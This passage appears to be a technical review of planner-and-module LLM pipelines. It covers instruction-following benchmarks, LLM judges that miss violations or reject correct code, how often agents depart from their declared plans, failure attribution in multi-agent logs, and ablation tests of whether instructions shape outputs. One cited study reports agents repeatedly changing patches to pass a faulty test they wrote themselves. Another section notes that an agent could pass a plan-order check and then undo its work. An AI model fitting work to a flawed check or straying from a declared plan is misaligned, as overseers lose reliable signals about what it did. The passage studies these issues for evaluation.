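A program also makes clear which text a constraint applies to. When a module receives one sentence and one instruction, the instruction can only refer to that sentence. In ordinary prompts, constraints often cover only part of the output. Goldstein and colleagues built a benchmark that attaches constraints to particular sections of a document, and found that frontier models struggle with its harder parts. *IFHierBench* (2026) nests constraints up to three levels deep.

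Some of the format constraints in ComplexIF are odder than anything a planner is likely to write, so a module should follow an instruction like "one sentence" much more often than a third of the time. In another respect the benchmark is too easy, because Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved in at least one of eight attempts. A planner can easily write an instruction that conflicts with the module's prompt or that the source can't satisfy.

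Letting a model reason before it answers helps considerably, raising Qwen3.5 27B's score on the format tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%. It also lengthened a typical Qwen3.5 response from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000, which is a lot for a module that rewrites a single sentence.

### How well model judges detect violations

Most outputs meet most of their constraints, which makes judges look better than they are. In MCJudgeBench, people labeled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no" according to whether a response met it. Of the 653 labels, 555 are "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time, and eight of the 11 judge configurations scored below 85.0%.

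The judges are more useful than this suggests, because they catch some violations that a constant "yes" would miss. A fairer measure is macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. A constant "yes" would score 0.31, and the judges scored between 0.44 and 0.64, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the best. They were weakest on "partial" outputs, which they labeled "yes" more often than "partial". This is a serious gap for step-level instructions. A typical "partial" case is the `compression` output on religious education, which covered cultures and perspectives but not why examining them matters.

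The same judge can also change its verdict when it reads the same response again. Over five runs with some randomness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict at least once on about 5% of constraints, and GPT-5.2 did so on 9% to 15%, depending on whether it reasoned first. Xu and colleagues found that any two of their three judges agreed on 94% to 96% of items, but this agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect).

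*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on difficult cases, keeping only checklist items on which four models disagreed when they judged each response against its whole checklist. The models then judged each of these items on its own. An item counts as easy if all four now agreed and hard if they still disagreed. For hard items, two reasoning models decided whether the response met the item. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on items that were met and its accuracy on items that weren't, so guessing would score 50%.

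| Judge | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |

GPT-4o was barely better than guessing on hard items. The score for o3 overstates its performance because o3 was one of the two models used to decide the labels. People who checked a sample of the labels agreed with them only 85.0% of the time, so differences near the top of the table mean little.

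The same benchmark shows why a harness should use code to check quantity limits. As a judge, GPT-4o was right on 68.7% of items about quantity limits and 61.3% of those about order, but 72.3% for required content and 79.0% for style and tone. Other judges had different weak points, and gpt-oss-120b was right on 94.7% of the order items. An engineer who wants a judge to check an instruction like "with the reason first" would therefore have to test it on instructions about order.

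The judge's accuracy also depends on how the harness prompts it. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 63.4% when it judged a whole checklist at once without reasoning, and 82.2% when it judged one item per call and gave its reasons before the verdict. The benchmark exaggerates this gap because it keeps only items that caused disagreement when models judged whole checklists. Still, a step's instruction usually has just two or three items, so judging each in a separate call is practical.

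### Judges that reject good work

Using a model to check whether code does what an English sentence requires is a closely related problem in software engineering. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired correct programs with faulty versions and asked five models whether each program met its requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict. Another asked for a verdict and then an explanation, and the fullest also asked for a corrected program if the verdict was no. The table shows how often three of the models rejected correct code from one dataset, HumanEval, with the share of faulty code they accepted in brackets.

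| Model | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% (2.4%) | 58.5% (0.0%) | 73.2% (0.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% (2.4%) | 34.1% (1.2%) | 36.0% (0.6%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% (8.5%) | 23.2% (7.3%) | 34.1% (5.5%) |

All three models rejected about a quarter of the correct programs even with the simplest prompt, and asking for a fix made each of them stricter. Some rejections may have been fair, since "correct" here means passing the tests, and a short description can be read more strictly than that. But in 14.1% of the wrong rejections, the main reason given was that the code broke a requirement the description didn't contain. An adherence judge could make the same mistake with a module's output, for example by rejecting "Repairs should take about five months" because it doesn't name the pool.

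A judge with too little context may also reject a good output. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), some models flagged code elements that weren't in their input, including parts of the standard Java library. A judge that receives one step without the rest of the program could similarly flag a name or pronoun that refers to something outside that step.

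The code results seem to contradict RubricEval, where giving reasons improved accuracy. One likely explanation is that Pan and colleagues had the judge write its reasons before deciding, whereas Jin and Chen asked for the verdict first. Reasons written after a verdict can only justify it, and asking for a fix may suggest that something needs fixing. RunAgent uses the safer order, with an explanation in one call and a verdict in the next. As another safeguard, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) proposes having the judge list the requirement's obligations before it examines the code, then check them one by one. A fixed list should make invented requirements easier to spot.

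### Passing both checks

Retrying a step until a judge approves it can produce output that the step's inputs don't support. In the religious-education program, a module that is retried until it explains why examining other cultures matters could add "because it builds tolerance". An adherence judge would probably approve the new sentence, even though S12 doesn't support it.

The harness therefore has to run both checks on the same version of the output and repeat both after every retry.

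## Checking the plan and whether the run kept to it

A run can pass the support check and the adherence check at every step and still give a wrong answer, because neither check tests whether the plan itself is correct. The earlier question was how many open pools have more than 500 members. The correct answer is one, Eastfield, because the only other pool with more than 500 members, Marsh Lane, is shut. Both runs below return two.

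| | What the planner declared | What ran |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plan, carried out exactly | Keep pools with more than 500 members; count them | The same two steps |
| Good plan, abandoned | Keep open pools; keep those with more than 500 members; count them | The last two steps only |

Both runs performed the same operations on the same rows, so their outputs are identical. Fixing the first requires a better planner, while fixing the second requires a harness that carries out every step. The second run is also more likely to mislead a reader. A careful reader can notice that the first plan omits open pools, but will find nothing wrong with the second plan and may trust the answer.

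### Errors that start in the plan

Plan-of-SQLs writes its steps in English and translates each into a database query. It provides good evidence on how often the plan causes wrong answers, because Nguyen and colleagues sorted all its wrong answers into two groups. In a planning error, every query ran but the plan led to the wrong answer. In a fallback error, a query failed to run, and the language model then answered directly and got it wrong. The table gives the share of wrong answers that were planning errors; the rest were fallback errors.

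| Planning errors, by model | On TabFact | On WikiTQ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.4% | 75.5% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the system got about 41% of WikiTQ questions wrong, so bad plans led to wrong answers on roughly 31% of all the questions. Nguyen and colleagues report no case where the translation step wrote an incorrect query. This suggests that mismatches between the English and the query are rare, although some of the queries that failed to run were presumably bad translations.

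Four of the six errors shown in the paper come from a missing condition. Two plans never check a player's name, one never checks a score, and one never checks a year. In a fifth case, the plan should have selected two rows in a single step. A plan could easily make the same mistake with the table of pools. To test whether Mill Road and Eastfield are both open, it might keep the row for Mill Road and then keep the row for Eastfield. Each step works only on the rows the previous step kept, so the second step finds nothing.

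Order matters for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues give a plan that tests a claim about the top-ranked athlete by sorting the table by rank, taking the first row and checking the name. Without the sort, the plan would check whichever athlete was listed first.

The planner's prompt already includes an instruction to check every condition and a warning that the order of steps is crucial. The model still made these mistakes, which is a good reason to check the plan separately.

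### A golfer missing from the table

The sixth printed error is odder. The system had to judge the statement that Thomas Bjørn of Denmark scored 68 + 71 + 76 = 215, using a table from the 1998 Open Championship. The plan was:

1. Keep the rows where the player is "thomas bjørn".
2. Keep the rows where the country is Denmark.
3. Keep the rows where the score is "68 + 71 + 76 = 215".
4. Return TRUE if exactly one row remains, and FALSE otherwise.

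This plan covers everything in the statement, in a sensible order. But the table spells the surname with a different letter, so the first step returned no rows. The next two steps filtered an empty table, and the last one returned FALSE, while the dataset's label is TRUE.

Every step did what its instruction asked. The first step returned an empty table because no row contained the exact name, and an empty table does not have exactly one row. A checker that went through the steps one at a time would therefore approve all four.

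Nguyen and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the error. The planner may be at fault, because it had both the statement and the table and could have copied the table's spelling. Or the label may be wrong, because the two spellings strictly name two different people. The second explanation is hard to accept when the country and all three rounds match. In either case, the trace shows that the first filter returned nothing, which is a useful sign that the step needs checking.

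Missing conditions are harder to notice because they leave no such sign. Step-level checks compare a step's output with its inputs and instruction, so they can't detect that a necessary step is missing. The program on religious education, for example, left out the constitutional questions.

### Checking a plan before it runs

A reviewer needs the question, the sources and the plan for this check, but none of the results. It could go as follows:

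1. **Coverage.** Before reading the plan, list what the question asks for. The original pool question has two parts, the reason for the closure and the length of the repairs, and each needs a step that produces it.
2. **Conditions.** List every restriction in the question, such as a name, a year, a limit or the word "open". Match each one to a step, or confirm that it already holds for the whole table.
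3. **Order.** Ask whether swapping two neighbouring steps would change the result. Two filters can usually swap places. But to find the largest open pool, a plan has to remove closed pools before it takes the largest. Otherwise it takes Marsh Lane, removes it for being shut, and returns nothing.
4. **Unused sources.** List the sources that no step uses, and read them for anything that would change the answer. The pool program leaves out S3, which is harmless. Leaving out S2 would lose the repair time.
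5. **Search values.** Confirm that each name the plan searches for occurs in the relevant column. This would have caught the golfer's spelling.

Ordinary code can list the unused sources and look up the search values. The other checks need a person or a model, and asking separate questions is safer than asking for an overall score. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a model rate plans from 0 to 3 without seeing how they turned out. The rubric included goal coverage, step order and tool choice. On a set of household tasks, the correlation between a plan's score and its success was never stronger than 0.18. With one model, plans in a style that averaged 2.84 succeeded 64% of the time, while plans in a style that averaged 2.53 succeeded 91% of the time.

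Average scores were mostly near the top of the scale, so there was little variation to correlate with anything, and different styles of plan also ran differently. Still, a score like this would be a poor basis for choosing which plans to run. The planner can at least use an answer such as "no step checks whether the pool is open" to identify what to fix.

The planner can also write the plan one step at a time, with each intermediate table in its prompt. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 83.5% on TabFact and from 48.9% to 59.3% on WikiTQ. On WikiTQ, writing the whole plan in advance had been no better than answering without a plan, which scored 49.2%. Their main WikiTQ result for Plan-of-SQLs is also 59.3%, so it probably comes from the one-step version. A reviewer can check each step as it appears, but can't tell whether a condition is missing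 until the planner has finished.

### How often agents keep to their plans

GenerationPrograms can hardly depart from its plan, because its harness reads the program and calls the modules in order. An agent, meaning a model that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, is more likely to do so, because its plan is only text in its prompt and nothing forces it to follow that text.

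Oota and colleagues measured how often agents follow such plans, using three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) and four benchmarks. ALFWorld has simulated household tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena have tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified has bug reports from real software projects. The model first declared a type of plan and wrote the plan. With the plan in its prompt, it then worked through the task in a ReAct loop, which alternates between reasoning and single actions.

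A rule-based program then checked each run. It removed anything in the plan that wasn't an action, then matched the remaining steps to the agent's actions. A run passed only if every step had a match and the matches came in the declared order, though other actions could come between them. In one printed example, the plan is to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visits two countertops before it finds the mug, which the check allows, and then does everything else in order.

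The table shows the percentage of runs that kept the declared structure, first for all runs and then by the number of steps in the plan.

| Benchmark | Model | All runs | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
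| Mind2Web | Qwen | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

Overall, the rates at which agents kept to their plans range from 12.1% to 67.9%. In their abstract, Oota and colleagues report a range of 22–45% "across three benchmarks", which excludes WebArena, where agents kept to their plans more often. That range also omits Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench, so the correct range for those three benchmarks is 12–45%. They attribute the better WebArena results to short plans, which they say average 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but their table gives averages of 5.1 to 6.7. If the table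 is right, WebArena plans are about as long as the others, and plan length can't explain the better results.

Some of the decline with plan length is expected, because one missed step fails the whole run. An agent with an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete 41% of four-step plans and 17% of eight-step plans. Gemma's decline on ALFWorld, from 49.6% to 4.8% with about two more steps, is much too steep to be explained by this effect alone.

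Models were especially bad at keeping to the structure of plans that divide a task into subgoals, with a success rate as low as 0.8% for Gemma on ALFWorld. But these plans were also about twice as long as simple sequences on ALFWorld, so it's difficult to separate the effect of their structure from that of their length.

### How much the order check can establish

People don't agree very well on what counts as keeping to a plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. The rule-based check agreed with each annotator about as much as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34.

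The check may also be too strict about plans that the model declared "sequential". Oota and colleagues define these as plans that the agent may revise as it learns more, yet the check compares the run with the original list. An agent that drops a step it no longer needs would fail the check. On ALFWorld, most of DeepSeek's plans were sequential.

Passing the check doesn't establish that an action worked, that the plan suited the task, or that any extra actions were harmless. For example, an agent could perform every declared step in order, then undo the last one, and still pass. A match also doesn't show that the agent acted because of the plan, since it might have done the same things without one.

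### Sending each plan to a fixed executor

Oota and colleagues propose fixing this by taking control of the sequence away from the agent. The model chooses one of four plan types, and ordinary code sends the task to an executor built for that type.

| Type of plan | What its executor does |
|---|---|
| Predefined | Follows a complete list without changing it |
| Sequential | Carries out one step, then revises the rest if necessary |
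| Hierarchical | Divides the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers |
| Search | Tries up to four plans from a fresh start, then has a model judge choose the best run |

Each executor keeps to its structure by design, so the researchers didn't apply the order check to these runs. But the structure doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the plan. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's hierarchical runs completed only about 16% of their planned units before reaching the limit on actions.

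Oota and colleagues report that, with DeepSeek, matching executors raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The higher figures come from applying the best single executor to every task, not from the router, and this requires knowing in advance which executor will be best. The table includes the router's own results.

| DeepSeek, success rate (%) | ALFWorld | SWE-bench | WebArena | Mind2Web |
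|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 | 5.8 |
| Plan in the prompt | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 | 3.8 |
| Router chooses the executor | 72.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 | 5.1 |
| Predefined executor for every task | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Best executor for every task | 91.8 | 44.2 | 58.0 | 5.7 |

The router improves results clearly on ALFWorld and modestly on SWE-bench. On WebArena it does slightly worse than putting the plan in the prompt. One reason is that the models are poor at choosing a type of plan. Shuffling each model's choices among the tasks would have produced about the same success rate, so the choices seem to reflect general preferences more than the needs of a particular task.

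The predefined executor is the closest test of whether following a plan strictly helps, because it only carries out the steps on its list. It scores 7.6 points higher than putting the plan in the prompt on ALFWorld and 1.2 points higher on SWE-bench, but 10 points lower on WebArena. Most of the larger gains therefore probably come from other features of the executors, such as revising the plan or trying several plans. Repeated attempts alone don't explain the 91.8% that search reached on ALFWorld, since three runs without a plan reached 52.6% with the same kind of judge choosing among them.

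### When leaving the plan helps

Abandoning a plan can be the right decision. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs by agents that fix software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. They measured compliance in three ways:

- the share of planned phases that occur in the run
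- the share of planned phases that first occur in the right relative order
- the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run combined, which falls when the agent adds phases of its own

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has covered two of the four phases, in the right order, with no additions. Its score is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.63. This is more informative than a failed order check because it credits the phases the agent carried out. Broad phases are also easier to recognise than individual steps. Two people and the automatic labels agreed almost perfectly on which phase an action belonged to (Fleiss' kappa of 0.99).

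Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models that Liu and colleagues tested. But each model also had 4 to 16 bugs that it consistently fixed only without the plan. In the cases they inspected, the plan had required a test that reproduced the bug. The model wrote a faulty test and then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

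GPT-5 mini's failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model tended to skip the test on easy bugs and follow the plan on hard ones, so closer compliance may just indicate a harder bug.

Agents generally did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan, though some of this was unrelated to planning. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 runs, and the harness eventually ended them. Repeating the full plan in the prompt every five steps raised success for all four models, and it is a small change to make when an agent strays from its plan.

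### Finding the step that failed

When a run fails, someone has to work out which step caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. They collected 184 failed runs from multi-agent systems, and three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure.

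GPT-4o then tried to find the same steps by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. The short logs below have at most ten steps, and the long ones have 5 to 130. "Answer given" means GPT-4o had the correct answer to the original task.

| Correct step found (%) | Short logs, answer given | Short logs, no answer | Long logs, answer given | Long logs, no answer |
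|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Halving the log | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Reading one step at a time was the best method, with an average accuracy of 14.2%, while random guessing would average 11.6%. On short logs without the correct answer, every method did worse than guessing. On the longest logs, accuracy was close to zero.

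GPT-4o was much better at naming the agent responsible than the step, and named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent is easier because the same agent may act many times, so a wrong step can still belong to the right agent. An approximate location may be enough to start debugging. On the long logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the labelled error 43.1% of the time.

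There is no comparable accuracy figure for people, because the experts' agreed labels served as the correct answers. The experts found the labeling difficult. Together they spent 84 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per log, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

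Better methods have raised the scores. *DoVer* (2025) reports that improved prompts raised GPT-4o's score from 6% to 24% when it read the whole log. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the best combination of methods found the right agent 72.3% of the time but the right step only 50.0% of the time. This combination first filters the log down to a smaller set of candidate steps, which improved GPT-5's accuracy on steps by 13.6 points.

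A planner-and-module system can do much of this filtering without a model. If the final pool sentence is wrong, only the steps in its tree could have contributed, and the program lists them. The definition of a decisive error also suggests a test, in which an engineer corrects the earliest suspect output by hand, reruns the later steps and checks whether the answer is now right. If B returned "five weeks" and changing it to "five months" fixes C, the error was in B.

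The same test can identify a bad plan. In the two-step program for counting open pools, each output is correct for its instruction, so there is nothing to replace and the answer is still two. The engineer has to go back to the planner and add the missing condition.

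## Testing whether the instruction shaped the output

A module's output can match its instruction perfectly even if the instruction had no effect on it. In the program on religious education, for example, the `compression` module dropped a phrase that its instruction didn't mention. But compressing a sentence always means dropping something, so the module might have dropped that phrase anyway. Finding out requires running the step again with a different instruction.

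### Five ways to change an instruction

The engineer keeps the module, its standing prompt and its arguments the same, and changes only the instruction. In the pool program, `merge(A, B)` has the instruction "One sentence, with the reason first." The possible changes are:

| Change | New instruction | What the rerun can show |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | (none) | Whether the module does this by default |
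| Make it irrelevant | "The library has a new roof." | Whether any extra text has the same effect |
| Swap it with another step's | "Say how long the repairs will take." | Whether the output changes to suit a different step |
| Contradict it | "One sentence, with the repairs first." | Whether an instruction can override the default |
| Paraphrase it | "Give the cause and then the repair time, in a single sentence." | Whether the effect depends on the meaning or on the exact words |

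The output should still meet the original requirement when the instruction is paraphrased. If it also meets the requirement after the other changes, that suggests the instruction wasn't needed.

Judges scoring the outputs should know the requirement but not which instruction the module received. Otherwise they may find a "reason first" structure because they expect one.

### Measuring the effect

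The effect of an instruction is the rate at which outputs satisfy it when the module receives it, minus the rate when the module doesn't:

effect = P(satisfied | instruction given) − P(satisfied | instruction withheld)

The numbers below are invented. They assume 100 runs of each step with its instruction and 100 without.

| Step and requirement | With | Without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `compress`: keep the reason | 97 | 90 | 7 points |
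| `compress`: drop the date | 94 | 35 | 59 points |
| `paraphrase`: give the length of the repairs | 99 | 99 | 0 points |
| `merge`: put the reason first | 96 | 91 | 5 points |

Only the instruction to drop the date has a clear effect. With 100 runs on each side, the margin of error for the 5-point effect is about 7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Scoring each requirement separately helps because a single score for the `compress` instruction would hide the difference between its two parts.

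These rates also suggest how likely it is that the instruction shaped the output in a single trace. If the instruction never makes the module keep a date that it would otherwise have dropped, then 35 of the 94 outputs without a date would have lacked one anyway, and the other 59 (63%) lack one because of the instruction. For "reason first", the same calculation gives 5 of 96, or about 5%.

If deleting an instruction has little effect, the module may be ignoring instructions, or it may already do what this one specifies. Deletion can't distinguish these cases, but contradicting the instruction can help. Suppose 93 of 100 outputs put the repairs first when the instruction requires it, compared with 9 when there is no instruction. In that case, the module responds to instructions about order, and "reason first" was redundant. A redundant instruction is harmless and may protect against an unusual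 input, but it doesn't explain why the module produced this output.

The main results for GenerationPrograms include no run without instructions, so the best evidence comes from related systems and from prompts in general.

### Modules that did not do what their names said

In neural module networks that answer questions about images, a module's name works a little like an instruction. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) tested whether modules did what they were named for. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program should use `find` to locate every dog, use `filter` to keep the black ones, and compare the two counts. One network correctly answered "false" even though its `find` module had missed a dog. It had learned to do some of the filtering inside `find`.

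Experts marked the correct output of each module for 536 examples from NLVR2, a dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs. The researchers gave the networks correct programs, so planning errors couldn't explain the results. The network with the most flexible counting module answered 71.2% of questions correctly, but its modules scored only 0.11 for faithfulness, an F1 score comparing their outputs with the marked ones. The object detector limited the best possible faithfulness score to 0.89.

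Subramanian and colleagues then made three changes. They used a simpler counting module that had no access to the image, so it couldn't do the other modules' work. They trained `find` and `filter` on labeled objects from another dataset. They also hid the rest of the sentence from each module, because a `find[llamas]` module with access to the word "eating" had selected no llamas, presumably by searching for llamas that were eating. Together these changes raised faithfulness to 0.47 and lowered accuracy to 68.7%.

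Modules can be made more faithful without losing accuracy. On DROP, a dataset of questions about text passages, extra training on the modules' outputs reduced their average error (measured by cross-entropy) from 11.2 to 6.5, while the score for final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Removing a module that could answer without the other steps also made the remaining modules more faithful, but it lowered the final-answer score by 2.7 points.

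Prompted modules aren't trained together on final answers, so they have less opportunity to do each other's work in this way, but it can still happen within a run. If `compress` leaves the date in, `merge` may drop it, and the final sentence will look as though `compress` had followed its instruction. Measuring an instruction's effect therefore requires checking the step's own output as well as the finished answer.

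### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, ran most of the tests in the table above on ordinary prompts. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates. Some described the task properly ("Are we justified in saying that…?"). Others described a different task, such as judging grammar, or inserted an unrelated sentence about boiling bonito flakes, or contained no extra text.

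Every model tested, from 235 million to 175 billion parameters, learned the task from a few examples just as quickly with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions. Models usually did much worse with templates that had no extra text, so having some text helped even when it was irrelevant.

Those models could work out the task from the examples, but a pipeline module often has none. T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, received no examples, so its result is more relevant. It was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between proper instructions and every other kind of template. Yet it scored 78% both with one of the proper instructions and with an instruction to judge whether the sentence was grammatical. Every sentence in the dataset was grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

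These results depend on an assumption about what a person would do. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo et al., 2023) tested that assumption with online workers and analyzed 504 responses. Each person began with a single test question and received no feedback. For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentence pairs where doing what the instruction said would give the opposite answer from judging whether one sentence follows from the other.

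People largely followed the misleading instructions. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do the usual task anyway, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like people, although its results varied widely between instructions. For example, when asked whether two passages had the same meaning, it still did the usual task every time.

People also did the usual task when the instructions were irrelevant. After an unrelated remark about Middle English, they were right 79% of the time, and the four models were right 67% to 83% of the time. Two sentences followed by a yes-or-no choice apparently suggest the task by themselves. Irrelevant text is therefore a poor test of whether a module can follow instructions. If `merge` writes the same sentence after a remark about the library roof, a sensible person might do the same. The contradiction test is better because following the instruction and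 ignoring it lead to different outputs.

### What has changed in newer models

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, applied the contradiction test to Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They instructed each model to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. Their failure rate is the share of items where the model still gives the ordinary answer, counting only items it gets right under an ordinary instruction:

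failure rate = P(ordinary answer under the contrary instruction | correct under the ordinary instruction)

This excludes questions that the model can't answer, which matters because a weak model often picks a wrong option by accident. For multiple choice, the effect defined above can also be calculated from their figures, with an instruction to answer normally in place of no instruction. It equals the rate of wrong answers under the contrary instruction minus the rate under the normal one. RACE-M tests reading comprehension, and ARC-C tests school science.

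| Model size | RACE-M: failure rate | RACE-M: effect | ARC-C: failure rate | ARC-C: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 95.7% | 1.2 points | 79.8% | 8.6 points |
| 2B | 98.0% | 0.5 points | 92.1% | 3.7 points |
| 4B | 80.7% | 15.7 points | 36.1% | 57.1 points |
| 9B | 25.1% | 68.2 points | 20.1% | 74.5 points |
| 27B | 4.2% | 90.8 points | 0.5% | 96.7 points |

The smallest models behave much like T0++ did, while the largest nearly always follows the instruction, which is a change since 2021. The difference matters for anyone who wants to save money by running simple modules on very small models, because a 0.8B `compress` module might write acceptable sentences that barely depend on the planner's instruction.

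Using a larger model doesn't completely solve the problem. On MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems, the failure rate fell to 5.2% for the 9B model but rose to 17.7% for the 27B model. The models may have failed to follow the instruction more often than these rates show, because returning some other wrong number instead of the doubled answer didn't count as a failure.

Wording also matters, and a paraphrase test would show this. Farajidizaji and Raina wrote each instruction in three ways. On financial news, where all three wordings told the 9B model to report the opposite sentiment, its failure rate averaged 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across the wordings. The model must therefore have ignored one wording at least 85% of the time and another less than 7% of the time. A planner that rewords its instructions from one question to the next could cause similar swings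 in a module of this size.

The tests cover one model family with its reasoning mode off, and their instructions are stranger than those a planner normally writes. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains more instructions of this kind, including requests for deliberate typos and wrong answers. An engineer could adapt this idea by writing contradictions suited to each module.

### Instructions tuned for a score

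A planner usually writes new step-level instructions for each question. The modules' standing prompts stay the same across questions, and engineers often tune them with software that tries different versions and keeps whichever scores best on the task.

*Beyond Prompt or Skill?* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Sparo, which tunes a main prompt, a library of written procedures called skills, and the rules that decide which skills to include. To choose what to edit, Sparo changes one of these while holding the others fixed and measures the change in task score. This resembles the tests above, except that they measure adherence. On CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about relationships, Sparo reached 69.0% with a 4B model, while a version without skills reached only 31.2%.

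The final choice between candidates depends on their scores, and nothing in the process checks whether a skill describes how the model solves the problem. Sparo's gain scores are also unsuitable for estimating an instruction's effect. They count only improvements, and for skills and routing they use the best of several trial edits, so chance alone can produce a positive result.

A prompt can score well without describing the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for such prompts. They instructed a model to write 24 candidates that avoided anything related to the task, and a filter rejected any containing forbidden words, such as "calculate" for mathematics. They kept the best five, generated variations on them and repeated the process for three rounds.

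With Qwen3.5-27B, the resulting prompts averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks. Prompts from PromptWizard, an optimizer that could describe the task, averaged 68.0%, and a standard request to reason step by step averaged 59.8%. On the three smaller models, the unrelated prompts did no better than the best ordinary method. Some of the large model's baselines also look low, such as 33% on a set of mathematics problems, so part of the gain may come from an answer format that was easier for the scoring software to parse.

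Even prompts made mostly of meaningless characters worked for some tasks. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they scored 55.2%, about the same as the readable unrelated prompts. However, the prompts seldom transferred to other tasks. One that the search had found for OLMo-3-7B on mathematics problems scored 89.7% on them, while one found for medical questions scored 14.2% on the same problems. Neither prompt was supposed to mention mathematics or medicine.

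When the output had to meet an exact requirement, the results depended on the model and the requirement. Qwen3.5-27B gave a prime number 65.7% of the time when told to directly and 15.4% of the time with unrelated prompts. For a number below ten, the figures were 78.0% and 18.3%. On the two smallest models, however, the unrelated prompts worked better than direct instructions for even, prime and small numbers, by 1 to 8 points. On GPQA, the 27B model also chose option A more often with unrelated prompts (99.7%) than when told directly to always choose it (92.2%). Those unrelated prompts used themes of being first, though, which hinted at the goal. Most step-level instructions are closer to these exact requirements than to a general demand for correct answers, so their meaning may matter more than the benchmark averages suggest. These results support that only for some requirements and mainly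 for the largest model.

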